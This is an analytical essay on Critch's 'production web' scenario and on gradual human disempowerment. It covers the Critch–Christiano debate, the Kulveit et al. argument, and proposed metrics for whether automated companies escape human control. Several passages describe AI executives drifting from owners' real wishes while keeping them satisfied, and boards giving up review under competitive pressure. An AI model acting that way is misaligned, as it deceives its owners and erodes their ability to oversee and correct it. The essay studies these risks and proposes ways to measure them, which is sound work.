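The volume of trade between machines can't prove whether people still control the economy. Machines already trade heavily on stock exchanges that people control, but an exchange can halt everyone at once, and Critch's network has no such switch. Critch argued about that harder case with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

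### A loyal company would trade the same way

Christiano accepted much of the story's economics, including that automated companies would trade with each other and that competition would push them to produce and reinvest as much as possible. But a company whose AI did exactly what its owners wanted would do the same to make them rich, so the trade doesn't show who gets the proceeds.

Two automated steel companies could have identical sales records but differ in whether their owners can take money out. Suppose each sells $10 million of steel a month to other automated companies. The owners of one ask for a $2 million dividend and receive it. The software that runs the other finds a reason every month to reinvest the money.

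Christiano mainly asked how companies that are disloyal to their shareholders could take over when every shareholder wants a loyal one. If shareholders everywhere end up with nothing, the AI systems inside the companies are knowingly working against the people they are supposed to serve. Christiano would call that a failure to align the individual systems, and the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

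### How quickly a spender falls behind

Critch replied that companies that only try to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also spend on other things, such as human well-being. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. He estimated that if the average savings rate is 99% and one owner saves only 95%, that owner's share of the world falls by about half in the time the economy grows 10,000-fold.

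Christiano didn't give a growth model, but a simple one is enough to check the estimate. Suppose everyone earns the same return *r* on their wealth, saves a fraction *s* of that income and spends the rest. Wealth then grows as

*W*(*t*) = *W*(0) × e^(*srt*)

If the economy as a whole saves a fraction *S* and grows by a factor *G*, a small owner's share of it is multiplied by

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

With *G* = 10,000, *s* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.99, the result is 0.69, so the owner loses 31% of the original share. Christiano's estimate of half was too pessimistic and understated Christiano's own case. The share would halve only after the economy had grown by a factor of about 28 million.

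The savings rate makes a huge difference, though. Christiano put the current global rate at only 25%.

| Owner saves | Owner's wealth after 10,000-fold growth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of income | 6,900 times as much | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300 times | 43% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Somebody who kept saving a quarter of their income would become ten times richer but lose 99.9% of their share. Christiano answers that people wouldn't need to spend so much, because a tiny part of a vast income can pay for safety and a good life. Taxes also usually move more money from high savers to low savers than low savers would lose this way.

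Saving 95% of investment income works if returns are very high. An owner with $1 million and a 3% return would have to live on $1,500 a year to save that much. With a 100% return, the same savings rate would leave $50,000 a year to spend. Christiano's numbers are therefore more realistic for a very fast AI boom than for ordinary growth, and they give little reassurance to people who live on wages and own almost nothing.

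### Critch's answers

Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. Small shortfalls in a very nearly aligned system could still multiply, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them.

Critch's account of how the corrections stop is more persuasive. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit the members less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano replied that it is a central example of misalignment when software keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting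 away from what they really want.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether the machines would cooperate against their owners. Critch thought that the parts of rival societies focused on production would work together unusually well. Christiano asked why an American widget maker would share its methods with a Chinese one when it could earn more by selling them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But ordinary companies make such deals when both profit, and their shareholders benefit, so the example doesn't explain how people would lose control.

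Another participant doubted that governments would allow this, since a handful of them could force a slowdown if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of extinction. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, rival cultures racing each other would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

Neither of them changed the other's mind. But Critch's account predicts that boards will review and overrule their software's decisions less often as competition increases. An assessor could look for evidence of this, and would learn much more about control from it than from a rise in sales between automated companies.

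### Work that never has a price

Machines can also take over much of the work in an economy without any trade being recorded. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets are efficient. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) explains, he answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. A company does a job itself when that is cheaper, and it stops expanding when one more task would cost as much to organize inside as outside.

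Suppose a company pays $30 in search and contract costs each time it hires an outside designer, and $20 in management costs when its own staff do the job. It keeps the work in-house. If AI agents reduce those costs to $5 outside and $10 inside, the company moves the work outside and agent payments appear. If they reduce the inside cost to $2 instead of $10, the work stays in-house and no payments appear. Machines could be doing all the design work in both cases.

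Economists disagree about whether agents will make companies smaller or larger. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that agents will make markets cheaper to use, so companies may shrink and buy more from each other, although the cost of switching between record-keeping systems could keep parts of them together. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents might also make large companies much easier to coordinate, for instance because a company can copy an improved agent across all its departments. That would favor a few giants that do nearly everything themselves.

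If the companies in Critch's story merged, their trade with each other would fall to zero, but the mines and factories would keep running as before.

### Invoices and rubber stamps

When companies trade, the paperwork rarely shows who made the decision. An invoice lists the buyer, the seller, the goods and the price. A company may receive the same invoice whether an agent or a human buyer chose its steel supplier. Monthly API bills don't show agents' decisions either.

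A record of human approval is better evidence of human control than transaction volume, but a person can approve a purchase without judging it. Someone who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At 4,000 orders, they have about seven seconds, which is hardly enough to judge a purchase.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a person is reviewing orders or rubber-stamping them. A person who approves 99% of orders may be paying no attention, or the agent may rarely make bad orders. A company could test this by slipping 50 bad orders, with doubled prices or unsuitable suppliers, into a month's work and counting how many the reviewer rejects. It would also need to check whether the reviewer had enough information to notice the problems.

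*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general danger as people keeping formal authority after they have lost effective influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. By that standard, a careless reviewer is a fairly mild problem, because the company can hire another one or slow the orders down. The problem is more serious if nobody at the company still knows how to choose a supplier, or if the company would go bankrupt while its staff relearned how.

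### Gradual disempowerment

Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers, whom it pays a total of $60 million a year, with AI models on its own servers. This adds nothing to the volume of trade between agents, but the handlers lose $60 million a year in income and the influence they had because the insurer needed them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many changes like this could permanently end human influence over society, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. The economic part of their argument goes roughly like this:

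1. The economy mostly serves people because it depends on them. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor.
2. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, much of people's spending disappears too.
3. Strikes and boycotts become weaker because companies no longer need the workers or customers who take part.
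4. AI systems make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers, since companies that check everything can't keep up with those that don't.
5. The economy then responds less and less to what people want.

In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. This resembles the bottom row of the savings table. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar future if AI respects human property rights, with humans and AI both accumulating capital while the human economy's share gradually vanishes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

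Wages might show early signs, but the existing data are hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of US GDP as remarkably stable for over a century. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), using a different series, finds that it has fallen by about 19% since 1960, equivalent to a drop from 65% to 53%. The paper attributes the decline to globalization, earlier automation and the growth of dominant companies. Since labor's share can fall this far without AI agents, a further fall wouldn't be enough to identify them as the cause.

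### Would the owners still be in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could vanish but argues that this wouldn't disempower everyone, because somebody would still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, developers can keep adding copies until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments can tax anything above that. Competition may also encourage owners to let AI manage their money unsupervised, but it doesn't give them a reason to give up ownership of it.

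On this view, the likely result is a small group of extremely powerful people. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power even though AI is well aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that property rights depend on the state, and that money can be collected in someone's name without them having much say over it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for "His Majesty", but the king no longer decides what to collect or how to spend it. Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown.

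The point about ownership seems right as long as courts enforce it and owners can spend their money. But most people own little capital, and if they lose their savings, they may have nothing to live on unless they can earn wages. For them, losing influence to a few billionaires might not feel very different from losing it to machines.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection, that such scenarios include forces that speed the process up but none that slow it down. People react to what they expect, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by believing it will fail. Fear of AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology has had its full effect.

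This is a good criticism of any forecast that only extends a trend, though Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence politics and culture, which would make a coordinated response harder. Resistance could also distort the payment data. If a law required a person to approve every purchase, the count of unapproved agent purchases would drop to zero, even if agents still made all the choices and people just clicked "yes".

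Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of major corporate decisions, its share of GDP, and the amount of "unsupervised AI spending". The share of decisions would be the closest measure of control. AI's share of GDP would be hard to isolate, because companies record what their AI earns as their own income. Unsupervised spending may be easier to measure, but adding up everything that agents spend would count some of the same money several times.

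### The same dollar at every step

Imagine three automated companies that together make robots. A mine digs up ore, a mill turns it into steel, and a factory turns the steel into robots. To keep the numbers simple, the mine buys nothing.

| Company | Buys | Sells | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | $0 | $100 of ore | $100 |
| Mill | $100 of ore | $180 of steel | $80 |
| Factory | $180 of steel | $300 of robots | $120 |
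| Total | $280 | $580 | $300 |

The companies' turnover, or total sales, is $580, but they have produced only $300 worth of robots. The price of the robots includes the steel, and the price of the steel includes the ore. Value added avoids counting the ore and steel more than once by subtracting what each company buys from what it sells.

Turnover can also change when production doesn't. If a broker buys the ore for $100 and sells it to the mill for $101, turnover rises to $681. If the three original companies merge instead, turnover falls to $300. Value added stays at $300 in both cases. Published totals for agent payments are turnover, so a chain of agents that each pass on most of a customer's money will look larger than one agent that does the whole job.

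Some payments involve no production. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their owners, with one paying the other to give way. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain constantly for slightly better deals. The number of payments could rise enormously while people took the same holidays.

Value added is a better measure of an agent economy's size, but it doesn't show who is in control either. The factory could sell its robots to a hospital or to another automated mine. National accounts would normally show $300 of value added in both cases, because they treat long-lasting equipment as an investment rather than as an input used up in production. A fast-growing production web could therefore look like a healthy investment boom. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to find out who uses the robots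 and whether the owners can withdraw the profits.

### How separate the agent economy is, and who designed it

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether someone designed them and how permeable they are to the human economy. Markets that already exist fit three of the four combinations:

| | Permeable | Mostly sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Project Deal, where employees' agents traded real goods | Magentic Marketplace, with invented customers and businesses |
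| Emerged without an overall plan | Agents that buy data through x402 or shop with cards | No clear example yet, but possible if people and agents find it hard to trade with each other |

Companies did design x402 and the other payment systems, but nobody planned the economy that is forming around them.

Tomašev and colleagues would like designers to consider separating agents' trade more from the rest of the economy, so that a crash among agents doesn't spread. They suggest, among other things, a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. x402 has little such separation, since most of its payments are in dollar stablecoins. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its agents couldn't do anything for people outside it.

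No single company can decide how permeable the whole system is. If one developer stopped its agents from spending ordinary money, customers could move to a competitor whose agents still did. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective-action problem. Critch's boards face much the same problem when they all want to slow down.

Companies in a production web with 100% closure could still sell to people and would use the same land, water and air. People could no longer stop the companies by refusing to supply them, but would still suffer the consequences of the companies' actions.

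A permeable economy can also do harm out of proportion to its turnover. Agents that schedule deliveries for a city's food shops might pay each other only a few hundred dollars a day, but if they all failed at once, the shelves could be empty within days.

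## Scale and growth that would confirm or refute the story

Critch's story includes claims about who trades with whom, what they buy and whether anyone can stop them. An assessor can measure most of these, but should decide in advance which numbers would suggest an early stage of a machine-run economy and which would suggest a niche. Otherwise, either side can explain away any result.

### A scorecard with thresholds

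The scorecard leaves out speed because stock exchanges have long been too fast for people to follow, and people still run them. It also leaves out unreadable records, which are hard to measure and have weaker support in the story.

Nobody seems to have published a set of thresholds, so the ones here are proposals, to be checked at the end of 2029. Only the 100% end point for closure comes from Critch.

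| Indicator | Measure | Late-2026 reading | Early stage | Niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agent-to-agent value | Yearly value of deals that pass the strict test, after grouping linked wallets | Probably a few million dollars at most | Over $1 billion | Under $50 million |
| No human sign-off | Share of agents' purchases, by value, that nobody approved individually | About 1%, with corporate buying unknown | Over 50% | Under 10% |
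| Closure | The formula in the next part | Unmeasured, probably near zero | Over 10% and rising | Under 1% |
| Onward payment | Share of agent sellers' income that they spend with other independent agent sellers | Unmeasured, probably very low | Over 20% | Under 2% |
| Physical goods | Share of agent-to-agent value that pays for materials, energy, land, transport or machines | Near zero outside experiments | Over 25% | Under 5% |
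| Subcontracting | Share of agent-to-agent value in chains of four or more owners | No published chain of even three | Over 10% | Under 1% |
| Ability to halt | Time and cost of stopping half the trade | Probably days, at little cost | Months, or over 1% of world output | A day, at little cost |

Results between the two thresholds would leave the question open. Even $1 billion would be a small economy, equal to about 0.004% of businesses' online sales in 46 economies in 2024. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put those sales at nearly $28 trillion (UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology*). But growing to $1 billion from between $1 million and $4 million a year would take eight to ten doublings in three years, or one about every four months.

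The share of agent payments made without human approval depends heavily on whether it is measured by value or by number of payments. x402 carries roughly $1 million a month after filtering, usually without approval of each payment. Agents on Stripe handle perhaps $80 million a month, and a person normally approves each order. The unapproved share is therefore about 1% by value. It would be around 98% by number of payments, though much of that comes from scripts and manufactured traffic.

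Companies may let agents buy without sign-off sooner than shoppers do. PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argues that business purchases may suit agents because such purchases tend to follow explicit rules. A company that already has a rule for who may buy what, and up to what price, can give the same rule to an agent. PYMNTS considers permission to spend a bigger obstacle than teaching the software to buy.

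An assessor should keep shoppers' orders for physical goods separate from trade between agents. The average such order on Forter's network was $249, but the goods went to people. The x402 sellers that Hodge could identify sold AI services, financial services, data and newly minted speculative tokens.

The trade would be easy to halt now because so much of it passes through a few companies. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator relayed 64% of x402 payments on Base, and the largest on Solana relayed 68%. USDC made up 99.6% of the value in Hodge's data, and its issuer can freeze it. A planned one-hour pause would show who had come to depend on the payments.

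Closure and physical goods should count most. If both reached the early-stage level while total trade between agents was still small, the idea of a machine-run economy would deserve much more attention.

### Closure as a formula

For a group of automated companies, closure is

*C* = Σ*a*ᵢ / Σ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is everything company *i* spends on inputs in a year, and *a*ᵢ is the part it spends with other automated companies. Inputs include wages and equipment but not goods that the company only resells. A company counts as automated if software chooses its suppliers and terms and nobody approves the individual deals.

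Suppose a robot maker and a steel maker are both automated and have no staff. People run the utility that sells them electricity. Their monthly purchases look like this:

| Seller | Robot maker buys | Steel maker buys |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | – | $30,000 |
| Steel maker | $40,000 | – |
| Human-run utility | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The two companies spend $70,000 of their $200,000 with each other, so closure is 35%.

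They depend on the utility much more than that suggests. The robot maker pays 60 cents of each dollar it spends directly to the utility and 40 cents to the steel maker. If the steel maker spends those 40 cents in its usual proportions, 28 go to the utility and 12 go back to the robot maker, which pays 7.2 of them to the utility. After these three rounds the utility has received 95.2 cents, and if nobody keeps a profit, its total approaches the whole dollar as the rounds continue.

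The same thing would happen at 95% closure, only more slowly. Below 100%, outsiders still supply something the companies may be unable to work without. An assessor should also list these outside inputs and estimate how long each would take to replace. Two networks with identical closure would be in very different positions if people supplied only office plants to one and all the electricity to the other.

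Closure can also jump or collapse when production stays the same:

- **The utility automates.** Suppose it buys $50,000 of gas a month from a human-run company. The three automated companies now spend $250,000, of which $200,000 goes to each other, so closure rises from 35% to 80%.
- **The robot maker and the steel maker merge.** The merged company buys only electricity, and closure falls from 35% to zero.

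The measure should include the rise to 80%, because it reflects a real change in who runs the suppliers. The fall to zero results only from who owns the plants, and an assessor can avoid it by treating each plant as a separate buyer and pricing what the plants send each other, much as companies do for tax when they move goods between subsidiaries.

### How many doublings away

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the time it needs to reach a target is

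years needed = doubling time in years × log₂(target ÷ current)

A reasonable target is 1% of world online retail, or $68.8 billion a year, which is large enough to matter and more than a niche market would reach. The research firm EMARKETER forecasts $6.88 trillion in online retail sales for 2026, according to Ecommerce Germany's *Global e-commerce in 2026*, and SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026) gives the same total. This roughly fits the official data. UNCTAD's *Business e-commerce sales and the role of online platforms* found that consumers account for less than a quarter of businesses' online sales in most economies, and a quarter of the $28 trillion in total business online sales is $7 trillion.

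Choosing the starting point is much harder. The table uses five:

- **Hodge's low estimate** of agents' x402 spending, $5,000 a month.
- **Ling and colleagues' lower and upper bounds** for independent x402 trade on Base, scaled from 280 days to a year. These include scripts as well as agents.
- **Agent-placed orders on Stripe**, $20 million over the Thanksgiving weekend according to Landymore. Agents' spending on Black Friday was almost double the previous Friday's, so the yearly figure scales up the weekend and then roughly halves it.
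- **Bain's estimate**, which Ehsan reports, that agents already make 0.2% of online purchases by value.

| Starting point | Value per year | Doublings needed | Years if it doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, low | $60,000 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 20.1 |
| Ling and colleagues, lower bound | $245,000 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| Ling and colleagues, upper bound | $26.4 million | 11.3 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
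| Agent-placed orders on Stripe | $940 million | 6.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Bain's estimate | $13.8 billion | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The answers run from about seven months to 20 years. With a six-month doubling time, the two ends of Ling and colleagues' range alone are more than three years apart.

The choice of target matters far less. ECDB's *Global E-Commerce Compass 2026* defines online retail more narrowly and puts it at just over $5 trillion, which would remove less than half a doubling from the growth needed. Using 1% of UNCTAD's $28 trillion would add two doublings. Online retail is also growing, by about 7% in 2026, so the target rises over time. This growth adds two years to the 18.1 years needed at a 12-month doubling time, but only a few weeks at a three-month doubling time.

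Reaching the target through shopping orders wouldn't create a production web, because almost none of those orders have an agent on the seller's side. The trade in the top three rows is closer to what Critch describes, but it is also mostly purchases at posted prices.

### Growth from almost nothing

Forter's growth rates are higher than any in the table. Its 16-fold rise in 90 days is equivalent to doubling about every three weeks, and its 197-fold rise over a year to doubling every seven weeks. Shopify's 3.3-fold rise is much slower, equivalent to doubling every seven months.

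The 197-fold rise can't continue for long. If agents' orders on Stripe grew that fast for another year, they would reach about $185 billion, or 2.7% of today's online retail sales. A second such year would take them to $36 trillion, five times today's online retail sales.

A simple model of adoption shows why early growth says so little about the final size. Suppose the growth rate is

*r*(1 − *N*/*K*)

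where *N* is the current share of the market, *K* is the share at which growth stops, and *r* is the growth rate at the very beginning. At a share of 0.05%, a product that will eventually reach 50% of the market grows 0.1% more slowly than it did at the start. One that will never get past 1% grows 5% more slowly. Sales data from a holiday season are much too noisy to tell these apart, so a future giant and a future niche look alike at this stage.

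Cumulative totals make growth look even stronger. Grigera Naón describes x402's growth on Base as exponential so far, from about 1,500 payments to 138 million in 15 months, an average of one doubling every four weeks. But if the total passed 100 million in the spring, as Chainalysis's June report suggests, it was doubling only about every 11 months by autumn. A total that gains the same number of payments every month keeps rising but takes longer and longer to double.

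The yearly or monthly flow is a better guide, and it looks quite different. Ling and colleagues counted about 145,500 payments a day on Base from January to June 2026, roughly a tenth of the November and December peaks. Hodge found that the number of agents on x402 rose in the spring and then fell back, while their spending stayed small. If that spending isn't growing, the formula gives no date.

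Growth becomes informative once the starting volume is too large for one campaign or a few enthusiasts to create. A sensible rule would be to start counting at $1 billion a year, exclude sales that depended on rewards, and look for at least three further doublings. Agent-placed orders on Stripe are now at about $1 billion a year, so their growth in 2027 will be better evidence than the 197-fold rise was. Payments between agents are still far below that threshold.

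### McKinsey's forecast for 2030

The best-known consumer forecast comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. In *The agentic commerce opportunity*, Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) expected agents to "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. The figures exclude services and business purchases, and are based on US census data and forecasts of how many people will adopt the tools.

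"Orchestrated" spending can include purchases that the shopper approves. In the shopping trip that Schumacher and colleagues describe, the agent finds products, presents a few for the shopper to review and approve, then fills in the payment details. They include agents negotiating with a shop's agent as one of three ways to buy, but don't say how much of the money would be spent that way. McKinsey's later *The automation curve in agentic commerce* repeats the worldwide range and says that agents could "mediate" it.

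Whether the forecast is on track depends on what these verbs cover. If any AI influence counts, sales are well on the way to the forecast level. Salesforce attributed $14.2 billion of worldwide sales to AI and agents on Black Friday 2025 (Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025)) and $262 billion over the whole holiday season, which is 5% to 9% of McKinsey's figure for a full year. If only orders placed by agents count, the $940 million a year on Stripe would have to double about 12 times by the end of 2030, or once every four months. Starting from Bain's estimate, doubling every six months would be enough.

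US online retail sales were $326.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 9.8% on a year earlier, according to US Census Bureau data that SAP reports. At that growth rate, they would total about $1.9 trillion in 2030, so agents would have to orchestrate roughly half of them to reach McKinsey's US figure, unless that figure also includes purchases in physical shops.

Other forecasters expect less. MetaRouter's *The Agentic Commerce Opportunity for Retailers*, a software vendor's marketing page, cites Morgan Stanley's projection of $190 billion to $385 billion in US online spending by 2030 and Bain's of $300 billion to $500 billion. The page describes the projections as converging, but McKinsey's highest US figure is more than five times Morgan Stanley's lowest.

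EMARKETER (2026) is more cautious still. In the main version of its November forecast, people continue to direct their own purchases because trust and technical standards hold agents back. In a separate scenario, agents handle everything from noticing a need to paying for it, with the biggest gains in food and household supplies. People could easily leave these purchases to a standing mandate, so they would be a good place to look for people signing off on fewer purchases themselves.

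### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The research firm Gartner's prediction is closer to Critch's story because it concerns companies. Gartner (2025) expects agents to act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, with more than $15 trillion passing through "AI agent exchanges". Gartner's *AI's Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* describes a shift to "autonomous machine-to-machine transactions". Such a shift would include much of what the production web requires.

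The two numbers probably measure different things. If at least three-quarters of UNCTAD's $28 trillion was trade between businesses, that comes to at least $21 trillion, and 90% of $21 trillion is about $19 trillion, not counting what companies buy offline. Gartner must therefore either expect many agent-mediated purchases to happen outside the exchanges or be using a narrower definition of business buying.

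Gartner's own survey suggests that business buying is still far from machine-run. Gartner (2026) questioned 646 business buyers in August and September 2025, and 45% had used AI in a recent purchase. They used it mainly to gather information about vendors and products, and 69% checked what the AI had told them with a human sales representative (Gartner (2026)). If asking a chatbot about vendors counts as an agent acting as intermediary, 90% by 2028 is plausible, but the figure would be almost irrelevant to human control.

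The forecast looks very unlikely to come true on time for autonomous trade. Pactum, the negotiation software company, has $55 billion of customer spending connected to its system. Even if agents had negotiated every dollar of that, the total would need to double every three months to reach $15 trillion by the end of 2028. Agents on Virtuals' ACP, where both buyer and seller can be software, had earned about $4.5 million in total.

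If Gartner's forecast for 2028 proves wrong, that wouldn't be much evidence against Critch's view, since Critch never predicted that date. It would mostly show that the forecasters had mistaken interest in a technology for use of it.

### What would refute the story and what would only delay it

A small amount of trade between AI agents in 2026 is only weak evidence against a story that places most of the risk after 2030. Suppose someone gives the story a 50% chance of being right, and thinks agent trade had a 95% chance of being small in 2026 if the story is right and a 99% chance if it is wrong. Seeing that trade is small should lower their estimate from 50% to 49%.

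The thresholds for 2029 are more useful, but passing them would be stronger evidence for the story than missing them would be against it. Suppose closure had a 20% chance of passing 10% by then if the story is right, and a 2% chance if it is wrong. Passing would raise a 50% probability that the story is right to 91%, whereas missing would lower it only to 45%. These figures are made up, but any early test of a slow process will have much the same imbalance.

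In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that how and when governments and banks fall behind doesn't matter, "only that they fall behind eventually". This could make the story untestable, because no evidence can refute a prediction that has no date.

In the fast version, 1d, mines and factories are under construction within six months of the currency's launch. x402 launched in May 2025, and 18 months later there were no such mines. So the launch of x402 didn't start version 1d, although a later launch still could.

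For the slow versions, an assessor can replace the date with a condition. Once automated companies make at least 10% of the sales in some physical industry and have done so for five years, any of these results would refute part of the story there:

1. **Automated companies don't prefer each other.** The test is to divide the share of inputs they buy from automated suppliers by the same share for human-run competitors. If automated companies buy 30% of their steel from automated mills and human-run ones buy 29%, the ratio is 1.03, and there is practically no preference.
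2. **Companies that keep human sign-off don't lose business to those that drop it.** This would count against the competitive pressure on which every version depends.
3. **Closure levels off well below 100%,** for example at 30%, although outside suppliers cost more than automated ones would.
4. **People halt a large part of the trade at a bearable cost,** more than once, and it doesn't simply restart elsewhere.

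The 10% and five-year figures are also proposals. Each industry should be tested separately, because a result for steel might not hold for freight. Critch acknowledges research showing that competition works differently across industries and sometimes raises standards.

Other outcomes would delay a machine-run economy without refuting the story. Agents might stay too unreliable to run a company, electricity might be too scarce, shops might keep blocking agents, or a crash might wipe out the crypto tokens that fund much of today's activity. In each case the competitive pressure would remain, but nobody would have tested what it does once automated companies are good enough. If the condition in the list hasn't been met by 2040, that would refute Critch's timetable but not the mechanism.

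Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, so a law that prevented a production web by requiring human sign-off everywhere would follow his advice and couldn't count as evidence that he was wrong. A comparison between two neighboring countries, only one of which required sign-off, would be more informative. If the strict country's manufacturers had kept their market share after ten years, that would be strong evidence against the race to loosen rules in version 1c. If they had lost half of it, the pressure would be real, even if owners still controlled the lenient country's factories.
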